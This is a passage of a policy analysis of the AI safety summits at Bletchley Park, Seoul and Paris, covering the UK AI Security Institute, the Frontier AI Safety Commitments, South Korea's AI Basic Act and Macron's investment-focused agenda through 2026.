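DSIT (2025), the department Kyle had left for another post that September, planned to give the institute £66 million for 2025–26 and then £60 million a year until 2030. This was somewhat more than under Sunak, when it had £100 million for two years. But officials noted that the new money was to "maintain current operations", and a flat £60 million will buy less each year as prices rise. A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £120 million, half of what DSIT had planned for the four years to 2030.

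On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) described the change as a turn towards defence and cited a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. There was also a good deal of continuity with Sunak, who had talked about biological weapons and cyberattacks in his Royal Society speech.

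Labour soon used the institute for announcements of its own. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, ministers announced that OpenAI would give £5.6 million to the institute's research programme on making AI do what people intend. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the programme's total funding at more than £27 million for about 60 projects. In May, when an MP asked what the government was doing to make sure companies developed AI responsibly, the minister Kanishka Narayan named the institute first, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

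The institute then survived another change of prime minister. Andy Burnham, also of Labour, took office in July 2026 and broke up DSIT, the institute's parent department (Saran, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, July 2026). In September his government made Jade Leung the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

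By the end of November the institute was helping to set the prime minister's agenda. Its directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they called this highly uncertain. Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to a parliamentary committee the next day, when he set out principles for an international agreement on AI. The institute also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

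The agreement on testing that Sunak announced at Bletchley Park had a weaker start. Shortly before the 2024 election, the Commons science committee found that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models before release. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the MPs wanted the next government to name any company that had refused access. Some companies had apparently not kept to the agreement, as Clifford had warned could happen. The AI Security Institute now says it regularly tests leading systems before release, but it still depends on the companies' cooperation.

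The summit explains less of this than Sunak's supporters might like, because the institute grew out of a taskforce that already had its £100 million when he announced the summit. The summit did give that team a deadline and foreign partners. In the run-up to it, Sunak also promised to turn the taskforce into an institute, which probably made the team harder to abolish.

The International AI Safety Report is a clearer product of Bletchley Park. Governments there agreed to back a review of the science of AI led by Yoshua Bengio, which no earlier body was doing for them. Bengio and his colleagues published an interim version in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, each shortly before the next summit. The institute's staff provide the secretariat, so Britain kept supporting the report under Labour. In August 2025, more than a year after the interim version, the United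 Nations decided to set up its own scientific panel on AI, which suggests that something similar would have come eventually without Bletchley, but later.

### The bill that Labour promised

Labour did more for Sunak's institute than for its own promise to regulate the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new government said it would seek to place requirements on the developers of those models, but it listed no AI bill. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records an answer from March 2025 in which a junior minister, Feryal Clark, was still describing an ambition to legislate. That October, another minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, was asked whether the institute would get binding powers. She replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

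In a debate that December, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), one MP called it "profoundly disappointing" that there would be no AI bill in that session of Parliament. The MP gave Britain's hosting of the first AI safety summit as a reason for the government to do more. Sunak had wanted the summit to win credit for Britain, and critics now judged his successors by it.

Burnham's ministers have been no quicker to bring in a dedicated AI law. Narayan (2026), by then minister for AI, told a committee chair in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, wrote that the government claimed to lead the world on AI regulation but was struggling to agree how far the rules should go. In December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international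 agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated law at home.

In October 2026 the government tried a less visible route. It added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). If Parliament passes the clause, Britain may get some of the powers Labour promised in 2024 without a separate AI bill.

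On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave one reason for caution, saying that a law that cut off Britain's access to the most advanced models would be "counterproductive", since companies build them first in the United States (Faisal 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). The institute also depends on foreign companies, as it can test only what they let it see. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor 2026) suggests that it had a difficult balance to strike between keeping Britain in touch with those companies and responding to growing calls for regulation.

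The institute did better than the bill because it costs only about £60 million a year, places no legal duty on any company, and gives ministers something to point to when asked what they are doing. This gives some support to the hollowing-out claim, since a respected institute may have made it easier to put off a law. But Sunak's government had already put off legislating in March 2023, before the summit or the institute existed, so neither can have caused the original delay.

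### Sunak's reputation after office

Gill's guess about a job in Silicon Valley was close. In October 2025 Sunak, still an MP, became a senior adviser to Microsoft and to Anthropic, two of the companies that had attended his session at Bletchley Park. He said he would give his pay to a charity he had founded with his wife.

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which then vetted former ministers' new jobs, thought there was a reasonable concern that hiring a former prime minister might seem to give the companies unfair access and influence while the government was still deciding how to regulate AI. It did not object to the jobs but set conditions. Sunak was not to use privileged information from his time in office. For two years after leaving office, until July 2026, he was also not to lobby the government for either company or advise them on bids for government contracts. The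 committee could not punish anyone who ignored its advice, and the government abolished it in October 2025.

Matt Clifford, who had organised the summit for Sunak, also went to work for Anthropic. He intended to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds research, much of it involving AI. Onwurah wrote to Narayan in September 2026 that this created "a clear conflict of interest". The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) reproduces her letter. She objected to Clifford holding both jobs at once, not to his work on the summit. Even so, two of the people most closely associated with Bletchley Park now had ties to a company whose models the institute tests.

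Self wrote in 2023 that the summit might give Sunak a legacy, and by 2026 interviewers were coming to Sunak to talk about AI. They included Elliott and, on the Tools and Weapons podcast, Brad Smith, although Smith is the president of a company that Sunak advises. Burnham's praise counts for more, since he leads the rival party and had no obvious reason to be generous. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he told MPs that it was "credit to Rishi Sunak" that the institute existed, and called it "a global asset". Sunak had been out of office for more than two years by then, and few voters are likely to have watched the committee hearing.

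## South Korea 2024: the Seoul summit and the aim of becoming a top-three AI power

South Korea hosted the second summit. Its president, Yoon Suk Yeol, used the slogan "AI G3" for his aim of making the country one of the world's top three AI powers. The name echoes the G7, but there is no G3 group. Few people expected South Korea to overtake the United States or China, so in practice the aim was third place.

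Yoon committed himself to the top-three goal on 9 April 2024, at a meeting with executives from Samsung, the memory-chip maker SK Hynix and the internet company Naver. He promised to invest 9.4 trillion won (about $7 billion) in AI and AI chips by 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Semiconductor Issue Review Meeting' Hosted*. He also hoped a successful summit in Seoul, then six weeks away, would strengthen South Korea's position in setting ethical standards for AI.

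Several ministries made the case for third place in a joint plan later that month, the *AI-Semiconductor Initiative* (2024). They wrote that only the United States, China and South Korea had their own cloud computing, AI chips and AI models, as well as public and private services that used them. South Korea was already in the top three by that test. But the ministries also cited a British index that had ranked it sixth in 2023, and they put its AI technology at 88.9 per cent of the American level in 2022, slightly lower than the year before. Because there was no agreed measure, a government could keep reporting progress towards the goal with little risk of being proved wrong.

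On 20 May, the day before the summit, Yoon's senior secretary for science, Park Sang-wook, told reporters that leadership on AI rules would raise South Korea's influence and give it a foundation for becoming a G3 power, according to Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*. The summit's connection to that goal is rather loose, because a meeting about rules doesn't produce chips or models, although it may bring in foreign partners and investors. South Korea was more certain to gain status, since it would be chairing a discussion among countries and companies it was trying to catch up with.

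### A president without a majority

Yoon announced the G3 goal the day before a parliamentary election. At the same meeting he reviewed plans for a 622-trillion-won complex of chip factories around Yongin, south of Seoul. On election day, the Korea JoongAng Daily editorial *Full support needed for AI development* said that if he had merely repeated the promise of the complex, it could have looked like a bid for votes in the "chip belt". The editorial called for substantial support for the industry.

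Yoon's party lost the parliamentary election, and the opposition took over 60 per cent of the seats for the rest of his term. Britain and South Korea had agreed on the summit the previous November, so the defeat can't explain why he hosted it. But the defeat did make the summit more useful to him, because a president can chair a meeting of foreign leaders without a parliamentary majority. South Korean presidents serve a single five-year term, so he could not seek re-election himself.

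Parliament had meanwhile failed to pass a draft AI Basic Act, which would have been the country's first general law on AI. Eom wrote in the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* that the failure left a legal vacuum and cast doubt on Yoon's top-three commitment. This was awkward for a government that wanted to lead the world on AI rules. Members of the new parliament put forward six AI bills between the end of May and early July, according to Ramage's *Timeline of the South Korean Government's AI Efforts*.

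The same chronology suggests that Yoon's interest in the subject was more than a response to an election. In September 2022 he called for voluntary international norms on digital technology in a speech at New York University, and his science ministry set out to play a central part in shaping AI norms. He raised the subject again in Paris in June 2023, and that September, before the Bletchley Park summit, his government published a "Digital Bill of Rights". The AI summit was also one of three large international meetings that South Korea hosted within six months, along with the Summit for Democracy in March 2024 and a conference on military AI that September.

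### A video call, a ministers' meeting and a forum

Yoon and Sunak, the co-hosts, chaired the leaders' session by video on 21 May, from 8.30 to 10 p.m. in Seoul, which was lunchtime in London and early morning in Washington. Ministers met in person the next afternoon for a little over three hours. Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'* expected the event to attract less attention than Bletchley Park, partly because a full summit in Paris was due within a year. Mozilla's head of public policy had already said she would skip Seoul to concentrate on Paris.

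The hosts held the ministers' meeting at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology, a modest Korean counterpart to Bletchley Park. It was the country's first comprehensive state-funded research institute and an early home of its supercomputers.

The South Korean government also held its own event, the AI Global Forum, at the same venue on the second day. The foreign ministry organised it, while the science ministry ran the ministers' meeting with its British counterpart. Much the same people attended both, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an assessment by the American think tank CSIS. The forum produced the Seoul AI Business Pledge, a result that the South Korean government did not have to share with Britain. Fourteen companies pledged to develop AI responsibly, spread its benefits fairly and support international standards. These promises are much vaguer than those companies made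 at the summit itself.

### Adding innovation and inclusivity to safety

South Korea dropped "safety" from the summit's title and made it one of three themes, alongside innovation and inclusivity. In his *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024) said he was hosting the meeting to widen the discussion to all three. He used "innovation" to mean free and open research that would give the world economy a new source of growth, and "inclusivity" to mean that people should benefit from AI wherever they live and whatever they earn. The leaders adopted all three in the Seoul Declaration and described them as interrelated goals.

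Both additions suited the host. Innovation was the subject of Yoon's domestic programme, and inclusivity continued the theme of his speeches about the digital divide. The ministers' statement also included South Korea's ideas on energy-efficient chips, which served its commercial interests more directly. In their April plan, the ministries had aimed to make South Korea first in the world in low-power AI chips, as a step towards third place in AI overall. At the summit, the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, promised to share "successful cases of low-power AI chips" with other countries. AI's electricity use is a real problem, so the subject deserved a place on the agenda, but South Korean companies also hoped to sell these chips.

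This shift towards the host's own programme fits the hollowing-out claim. The CSIS researchers saw some merit in the criticism that the new topics diluted what had made the first summit distinctive, but they also judged that Seoul had achieved something substantial on safety. Ten countries and the EU agreed to link their AI safety institutes in a network, and Japan, Canada and South Korea had all announced plans for their own institutes. Ministers from a larger group of countries agreed to work out, before the Paris summit, at what point an AI model's capabilities would pose severe risks, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. The extra themes took up time at the summit and space in its texts, but there is little sign that they pushed safety out in 2024. They did make it easier for a later host to treat safety as one subject among several.

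### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The summit's most specific result came from companies. Sixteen of them agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung, Naver and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists what they promised:

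- Each company would publish a framework for measuring the risks of its frontier models, if it had not done so already.
- The framework would state when a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it, and how the company would avoid reaching that threshold.
- If a company could not keep the risk below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.
- The companies would do this before the Paris summit, early in 2025.

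Under the third promise, each company would choose its own threshold, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and would face no penalty for crossing it. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments in the same press release but wrote that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

There was already reason to doubt such promises, because Politico had reported in late April that three of the four large developers that agreed to early testing at Bletchley Park had not yet given the British institute access. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, and the ministry answered that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

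A published document with a due date is easy to check, unlike most summit promises. The short video call at the centre of the summit had little to do with producing the commitments. Britain announced them as the talks were getting under way, so negotiators must have settled them beforehand, with the leaders' meeting as their deadline.

OpenAI had already adopted a framework of this type in 2023, and British officials acknowledged that the commitments built on earlier voluntary promises to the White House and on a G7 code of conduct. Signing required almost nothing new from a company that already had a framework, and it put some pressure on competitors to write one.

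British officials probably did much of the preparation. They had brought many of the same companies to Bletchley Park six months earlier and were in regular contact with them through the AI Safety Institute. The British government also published the text and kept the list of signatories. The update history of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that it was still adding organisations on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit and seven months after Sunak had left office. A first-time host working alone would have found it hard to get 16 companies from several continents to agree on anything so detailed in half a year. This doesn't prove that Britain wrote the commitments, and South Korea had its own influence with Samsung and Naver.

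The promised meeting in Paris gave the companies a deadline and an audience for their frameworks. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the signatory Inflection AI, said he looked forward to discussing his company's framework there.

The British government also claimed credit. Sunak called the commitments a world first. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, attributed the summit's progress to the "Bletchley Effect" and twice mentioned her own role. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, she described Bletchley Park as a summit "which I spearheaded". Yoon's government wanted to show that it was leading on AI rules, and Sunak's wanted to show that Bletchley Park had produced results. Both therefore had good reason to press the companies for commitments, which supports the political-will claim. Some of the frameworks would have appeared anyway, but probably not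 from so many companies by the same date.

### From Yoon's fall to the AI Basic Act

Yoon used the summit at home that September, when he launched a presidential committee on AI. For the launch, he chose the Seoul hotel where the AI program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024), South Korea's Office of the President listed the Seoul Declaration among his achievements, and he repeated the promise to make the country one of the top three AI powers, now with a deadline of 2027, the year his term was due to end.

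The summit had evidently not made President Yoon popular. *South Korea's AI ambitions face daunting hurdles* (Yoo, 2024) reported that his approval rating was close to its lowest ever. The parliamentary committee responsible for AI was spending far more time fighting about broadcasting than on AI. Tax revenue was likely to fall 29.6 trillion won short of its target, and the government had refused to raise AI spending to match countries such as Canada and France. Spending less than those countries will make it difficult for South Korea to become a top-three AI power.

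In May 2024, Yoon told the other leaders that South Korea would set up an AI safety institute, and it opened on 27 November. Six days later he declared martial law. Parliament overturned the declaration within hours and impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

Parliament passed the AI Basic Act while Yoon was suspended. The ruling and opposition parties had agreed on it, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). There is no good evidence that the summit led to the act, since a draft that existed before the summit still failed. But the act gave two of Yoon's projects a legal basis. It provides for a national AI committee chaired by the president and for the safety institute, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley.

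The act came into force on 22 January 2026. Companies must label AI-generated content, and people must oversee AI that has a high impact in fields such as health care and nuclear safety. Developers of the most powerful models, defined by the computing power used in training, have additional safety duties, but The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI* reported that only a limited number of models would qualify. A company that fails to label content properly faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but the government is generally holding off on investigations and fines for at least the first year. The science ministry calls its approach "minimum regulation", according to the US government's International Trade Administration.

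According to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026), South Korean officials called their AI act the world's first comprehensive set of AI laws. The EU had adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the officials argued that South Korea's law took effect all at once, while the EU is phasing in its own. Start-ups complained that the wording was vague and that compliance could hold them back.

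### The same slogan under President Lee

Lee Jae Myung, who had led the opposition to victory in the 2024 parliamentary election, won the presidency in June 2025 and kept Yoon's slogan about becoming a top-three AI power. The AI strategy committee he launched that September made this its stated vision and repeated it in the *Korea AI Action Plan* (2026). Asia Business Daily's *One Year of Laying the Groundwork* reports that in May 2026 his science ministry described his first year in office as laying the groundwork for a top-three AI power. Yoon's office had described the Seoul summit the same way two years earlier.

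President Lee has also used summits, though differently. On 24 July 2026 he held one in San Francisco for South Korean business leaders and the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and issued a "San Francisco AI Declaration". Chanlett-Avery and Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, reported that South Korea announced $950 billion of AI initiatives there, more than half of it from a deal between Nvidia and SK Hynix. At the G7 summit in June, President Lee had argued that AI should bring inclusive growth and not become a privilege for the few, a message close to Yoon's in Seoul.

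Lee has put much more public money behind the top-three slogan than Yoon did. In November he asked parliament for 21.3 trillion won for AI and three industrial megaprojects in 2027, nearly twice the amount for 2026, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea's Lee vows to make bold AI investment* (2026). Prokerala's *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead global AI race* (2026) reported that later that month, at a ground-breaking ceremony for a huge data centre on the east coast, he said he wanted South Korea to be a country that "sets global standards".

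It remains hard to say how close South Korea is to third place. Stanford University researchers counted five notable South Korean models released in 2025, fewer than in the United States or China, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea Targets Top-Three AI Status as Model Output Trails Rivals* (2026). South Korea could still rank third while trailing those two countries.

The safety institute has had far less attention than the data centres. In September 2026 it had only six technical staff to evaluate models, according to a member of Lee's own party quoted in the ZDNet Korea article *Major Countries Step Up Checks on AI Risks* (Kim Dong-won, 2026). It had kept its test results private since it opened and decided only in June to start publishing them gradually, as Lee Na-yeon (2026) reported in *An End to Evaluation in the Dark*. In June it also signed an agreement with OpenAI to work together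 on high-risk areas of AI.

The institute has too few staff for its ambitions. In *Towards a Country That Verifies AI Risks* (2026), Kim Dong-won described South Korea's hope of becoming a third-party evaluator that could test American and Chinese models if neither country would let the other do so. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, has also been thinking about users in South Korea. Shortly before the institute's second anniversary, he told Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI Risks Are Only Beginning*, that a state that had decided to turn the country into an AI society could not leave people with nowhere to discuss their new worries about it.

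## France 2025: Macron's summit and the turn from safety to investment

Emmanuel Macron hosted the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, when he had little control over domestic policy. In June 2024 he had called an early parliamentary election and lost his majority in the lower house, and that December parliament brought down his prime minister, Michel Barnier. According to Bloomberg's *Macron's G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026), the loss of the majority halted his programme of corporate tax cuts, labour-market reform and faster approval for industrial projects. His wider effort to bring industry back to France had also largely failed, so the idea of France as an AI hub became central to his economic message.

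A summit suited Macron, who had no parliamentary majority, much as one had suited Yoon. But the election wasn't why he hosted it, since Sunak had promised at Bletchley Park, seven months before Macron called the vote, that France would hold a summit. Macron was interested in AI even earlier, and launched a national strategy for it in 2018, the year after he took office. His AI envoy, Clara Chappaz, told Bloomberg that the strategy came from his "intuition that France had everything", and listed mathematicians, nuclear energy and a growing number of start-ups.

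French law bars Macron from seeking a third term in 2027. Like Yoon, he could not run again, so he more likely used the summit to impress investors and other governments and to secure his place in history than to win votes for himself.

### A new name and a much larger event

Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit. South Korea dropped "safety" from the title, and France put "action" in its place. *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) quotes Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, explaining the change on a podcast. She said that talk of safety tended to focus on the risks and stop people from "being on the front foot". After two summits, she added, the organisers also wanted to show that governments were "not just meeting to meet".

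The Paris summit was also far larger, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, while Britain had capped attendance at 100 people, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Laura Caroli, a researcher at the think tank, thought the larger size made agreement much harder but helped France attract interest and investment. The French government made the two-day summit part of an "AI Action Week", which included a scientific conference, a cultural weekend open to the public, a dinner at the Élysée Palace and a "Business Day" at Station F, a large start-up campus. Business Day took place on the same day as the leaders' session.

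The organisers divided the agenda into five tracks: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust. The Élysée's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* described the summit as a chance to "take stock" of the safety promises companies had already made, so the organisers were not planning to ask for many new ones. Bouverot saw no evidence yet that an AI system could escape human control, and the agenda did not mention the possibility.

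French officials had reasons for this beyond publicity. *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) describes a report by a government-appointed commission that Bouverot had co-chaired. The commission's members largely dismissed the dangers of frontier AI as hype and suspected governments of using them to justify rules that would protect the dominant American companies. For instance, they objected to an American order requiring computing providers to report when foreigners train powerful models, which they saw as a way to slow down and spy on foreign developers. Macron had been promoting openness in AI and a European "third way" between the United States and China since at least 2018.

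The commission finished its work in early 2024, before the snap election, and Pouget wrote in July that France had given frontier risks a lower priority. Macron's loss of his majority therefore didn't cause the change of theme, though it gave him more reason to want investment news from the summit. Donald Trump's return to the White House in January 2025 also came too late to have caused it.

The French view of AI also suited French companies. Mistral, a Paris start-up, publishes many of its models openly, and France had almost stopped the EU's AI Act from passing while trying to weaken its rules on powerful models. Pouget warned that France would have to persuade other countries that it was doing more than protecting its own would-be champions.

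### The Paris statement and the Bletchley text

The changes are easiest to see in the two declarations. Fifty-eight countries endorsed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain did not. The comparison below uses the full Paris text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) and the UK Government text of the Bletchley Declaration.

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Paris statement (2025) |
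|---|---|---|
| The most capable models | The main subject, with a warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | No mention |
| Misuse and loss of control | Concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and models that do not follow human intent | A promise to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information |
| Work | One word in a list of areas that already use AI | A priority, with a network of observatories to study the effects on jobs |
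| Energy and climate | Fields in which AI could help | AI's own energy use, with an observatory involving the International Energy Agency |
| Developing countries | Support for building their AI capacity | The first priority listed, with a new platform for public-interest AI |
| Market concentration | No mention | Something for governments to avoid |
| Open models | No mention | A focus of the proposed solutions |

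"Risk" or "risks" appears more than a dozen times in the Bletchley text and once in the Paris one. The Paris signatories still asked for AI that was "safe, secure and trustworthy", praised the two earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety, and noted the companies' voluntary commitments. CSIS therefore exaggerated slightly when it wrote that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents.

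The Paris summit dropped the work on frontier AI. Its statement contains none of the thresholds for severe risk that ministers at Seoul had promised to work out by then, and no plan to set them.

### "Plug, baby, plug"

The French government started promoting the summit as a national occasion well before it opened. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), first published in January, said Paris would become the AI "capital of the world". In the introduction to the press kit, Bouverot noted that the city had hosted the Olympic Games six months earlier. Four pages of the kit cover France's strengths in AI, including its rise to third place in one part of an international ranking. Britain and South Korea had also cited measures that ranked them third.

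On 6 February the government's Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle (2025), a committee of ministers, issued a dossier on making France "une puissance de l'IA" (an AI power). On 9 February Macron posted a series of deepfakes of himself online to promote the summit, a clear case of what Mayhew called advertising.

That evening Macron announced in a television interview that the summit would bring €109 billion of AI investment to France, as Reuters' *France to invest 109 billion euros in AI, Macron announces* (2025) reported. He called this the "equivalent for France" of Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre project that Trump had promoted the month before, according to Desmarais's *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit*. By speaking on the eve of the summit, he got the figure into the news before any other leader had taken the stage. The interview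 appeared on the French public channel France 2 and the Indian outlet Firstpost, according to France Alumni's *The challenges of AI* (2025). It therefore also reached the home audience of his co-chair, Narendra Modi.

Macron closed the first day with a speech at the Grand Palais. The transcript, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), shows that his message differed somewhat between French and English. In a short French opening, he called the €109 billion a message of pride and promised to defend copyright, human creativity and children. He then switched to English for a much longer pitch to investors about data centres, electricity and permits. He told them they had to choose Europe and France for AI and that "this is exactly what this summit is about".

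Macron's main selling point was electricity. Playing on "drill, baby, drill", Trump's slogan for oil and gas, he said that in France "it's just 'plug, baby, plug'". He said that the country got more than 75 per cent of its power from nuclear energy, had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before, and had identified 35 sites for data centres.

He also promised to build quickly, and cited as proof the cathedral of Notre-Dame, which France had restored in five years after the 2019 fire (Hallam, 2025, *Macron says France will apply 'Notre Dame strategy' on AI*). Macron described the method: "You decide, you streamline all the procedures, somebody is in charge and you deliver." The cathedral was a good example for a politician who needed people to believe him, because anyone in Paris could see that it had reopened. But he could not do the same for data centres on his own authority. His officials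 wanted to classify them as projects of major national interest, which would speed up planning and grid connections, and this required parliament to pass a bill.

Macron presented the summit as good for Europe as well. He called it a "wake-up call" for European strategy, asked for simpler rules and a deeper single market, and urged European companies to buy from one another. CSIS noted that he described the European model of AI in terms of intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children, and left out the fundamental rights and safety on which the EU had built its approach. He did not mention the dangers of advanced models in the speech, though he said leaders would discuss "smart regulation" the next day.

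### The dispute over safety

Several experts at the summit thought France had pushed safety aside. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the event a "missed opportunity" in a company statement. He wanted the next summit to focus on keeping democracies ahead in AI, on the technology's risks and on its disruption of the economy. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, complained of "appeasing words that lack substance" (Davies, 2025, *'Devoid of any meaning'*). His institute had urged countries not to sign the summit declaration.

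Others were disappointed for different reasons. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, told Davies that the statement did not deal adequately with "real-world risks and harms", by which he meant harms that researchers could already see. He also wanted more on unequal access to computing power. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique said that words such as "sustainable" and "inclusive" were "devoid of any meaning" unless governments agreed on definitions. The organisers had widened the agenda to include many of the subjects that critics of Bletchley Park cared about, but Leslie and Galissaire still found little of substance in the statement.

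Galissaire was harsher in GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez-faire*, where she said the summit "looked more like a self-promotion campaign by France" than a high-level international meeting. She thought leadership in AI should be a goal for the EU, not for individual member states. Mark Scott of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said France paid "lip service" to the need for rules but supported them only in ways that helped French companies compete.

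The companies' behaviour in Paris is better evidence than any of these verdicts. Many signatories of the Seoul commitments had published their safety frameworks by the summit, as promised. According to CSIS, none presented its framework at the event, and they used the stage to talk about innovation and show new products. The summit deadline had worked, but the host had not scheduled time to discuss the results. This supports the hollowing-out claim fairly directly, because the French government had ample time for that discussion in a week of events and chose to use it for other things.

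Some work on safety continued around the Paris summit. Researchers discussed loss of human control at some of the roughly 100 side events, where Yoshua Bengio was a frequent speaker. A week before the summit, France announced INESIA, its counterpart to the AI safety institutes. But some European officials told CSIS that, given the lack of tangible results, they were considering asking for an end to the summits and relying on existing bodies such as the UN.

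### The organisers' reply and the Current AI foundation

The organisers argued that a narrow agenda had kept most of the world out. According to their press kit, seven countries took part in all the main international AI initiatives and 119 in none. More than 700 people and organisations had joined the summit's working groups, and those the organisers consulted around the world had said they did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI. The organisers saw the concentration of AI in a few private companies as a danger because it threatened the sovereignty of countries with no influence over the technology. They also blamed scarce data and scattered public-interest projects for missed chances to solve problems such as cancer.

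A government with no frontier AI company and little computing power has good reason to care more about access than about testing models it will never build. But the organisers could have continued the work on severe risks alongside the new subjects, as the hosts in Seoul had done.

Their claim to have included everyone was also overstated. The CGT (2025), one of France's largest trade union confederations, strongly regretted that the government had not formally asked it or the other French unions to help design the summit, especially since one of the five tracks was about the future of work. The government had asked the CGT only for a written contribution.

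The main new institution was Current AI, a foundation that Macron launched on the second day with $400 million from the French government, philanthropists and companies. It was to pay for open datasets and open-source tools, and to measure AI's social and environmental effects. Desmarais reported that eleven governments supported it. A working group of more than 200 people had been preparing the project since the previous June, but so many governments and donors would probably not have agreed on it by February 2025 without a summit to announce it at. Current AI is the best evidence from Paris for the political-will claim, although $400 million is less than 0.5 per cent of the investment total Macron was advertising.

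Some other initiatives used the summit mainly as a launch date. One was ROOST, a non-profit that offers free online safety tools, including tools for reporting child sexual abuse material. Foundations and the founders of Discord, OpenAI and Roblox supported it.

The summit probably had more effect on the debate about AI's energy use. According to the leaders' statement, this was the first summit to discuss the subject, and France helped to start a coalition of governments and companies for sustainable AI. Müller and Spielkamp run AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, they were otherwise doubtful about the event, but they wrote that the question of AI's own sustainability had entered international politics and was "there to stay". Galissaire also welcomed the planned energy observatory. The subject suited France,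 which had low-carbon electricity to sell, much as low-power chips had suited South Korea.

### Project Marengo and the G7 at Evian

Macron had another chance to use the theme when France chaired the G7 in 2026. The leaders met from 15 to 17 June at Evian, a resort in the French Alps, when he had less than a year left in office. Bloomberg reported that his advisers called his AI effort "Project Marengo", after the battle of 1800 that Napoleon won through speed and decisive action, and that secured his hold on power.

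Macron had recently persuaded the Japanese investor SoftBank to promise up to €75 billion for French projects. *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the pitch in its headline as "built on other people's billions" and said Macron was betting on AI to define his legacy.

On the last day, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the leaders for a working lunch. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) calls it only the second formal session with business leaders in the G7's history. The first was also in France, when President Nicolas Sarkozy brought internet executives to Deauville in 2011.

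The official theme of the lunch was the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI. Macron now talked about safety much more than he had in Paris. Newsday reported his view that governments should not leave the task to technology companies. At the close, he called for stronger international regulation, according to DPA's *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies* (2026). The week before, the Trump administration had stopped foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of such models, but called their response "strictly nationalist".

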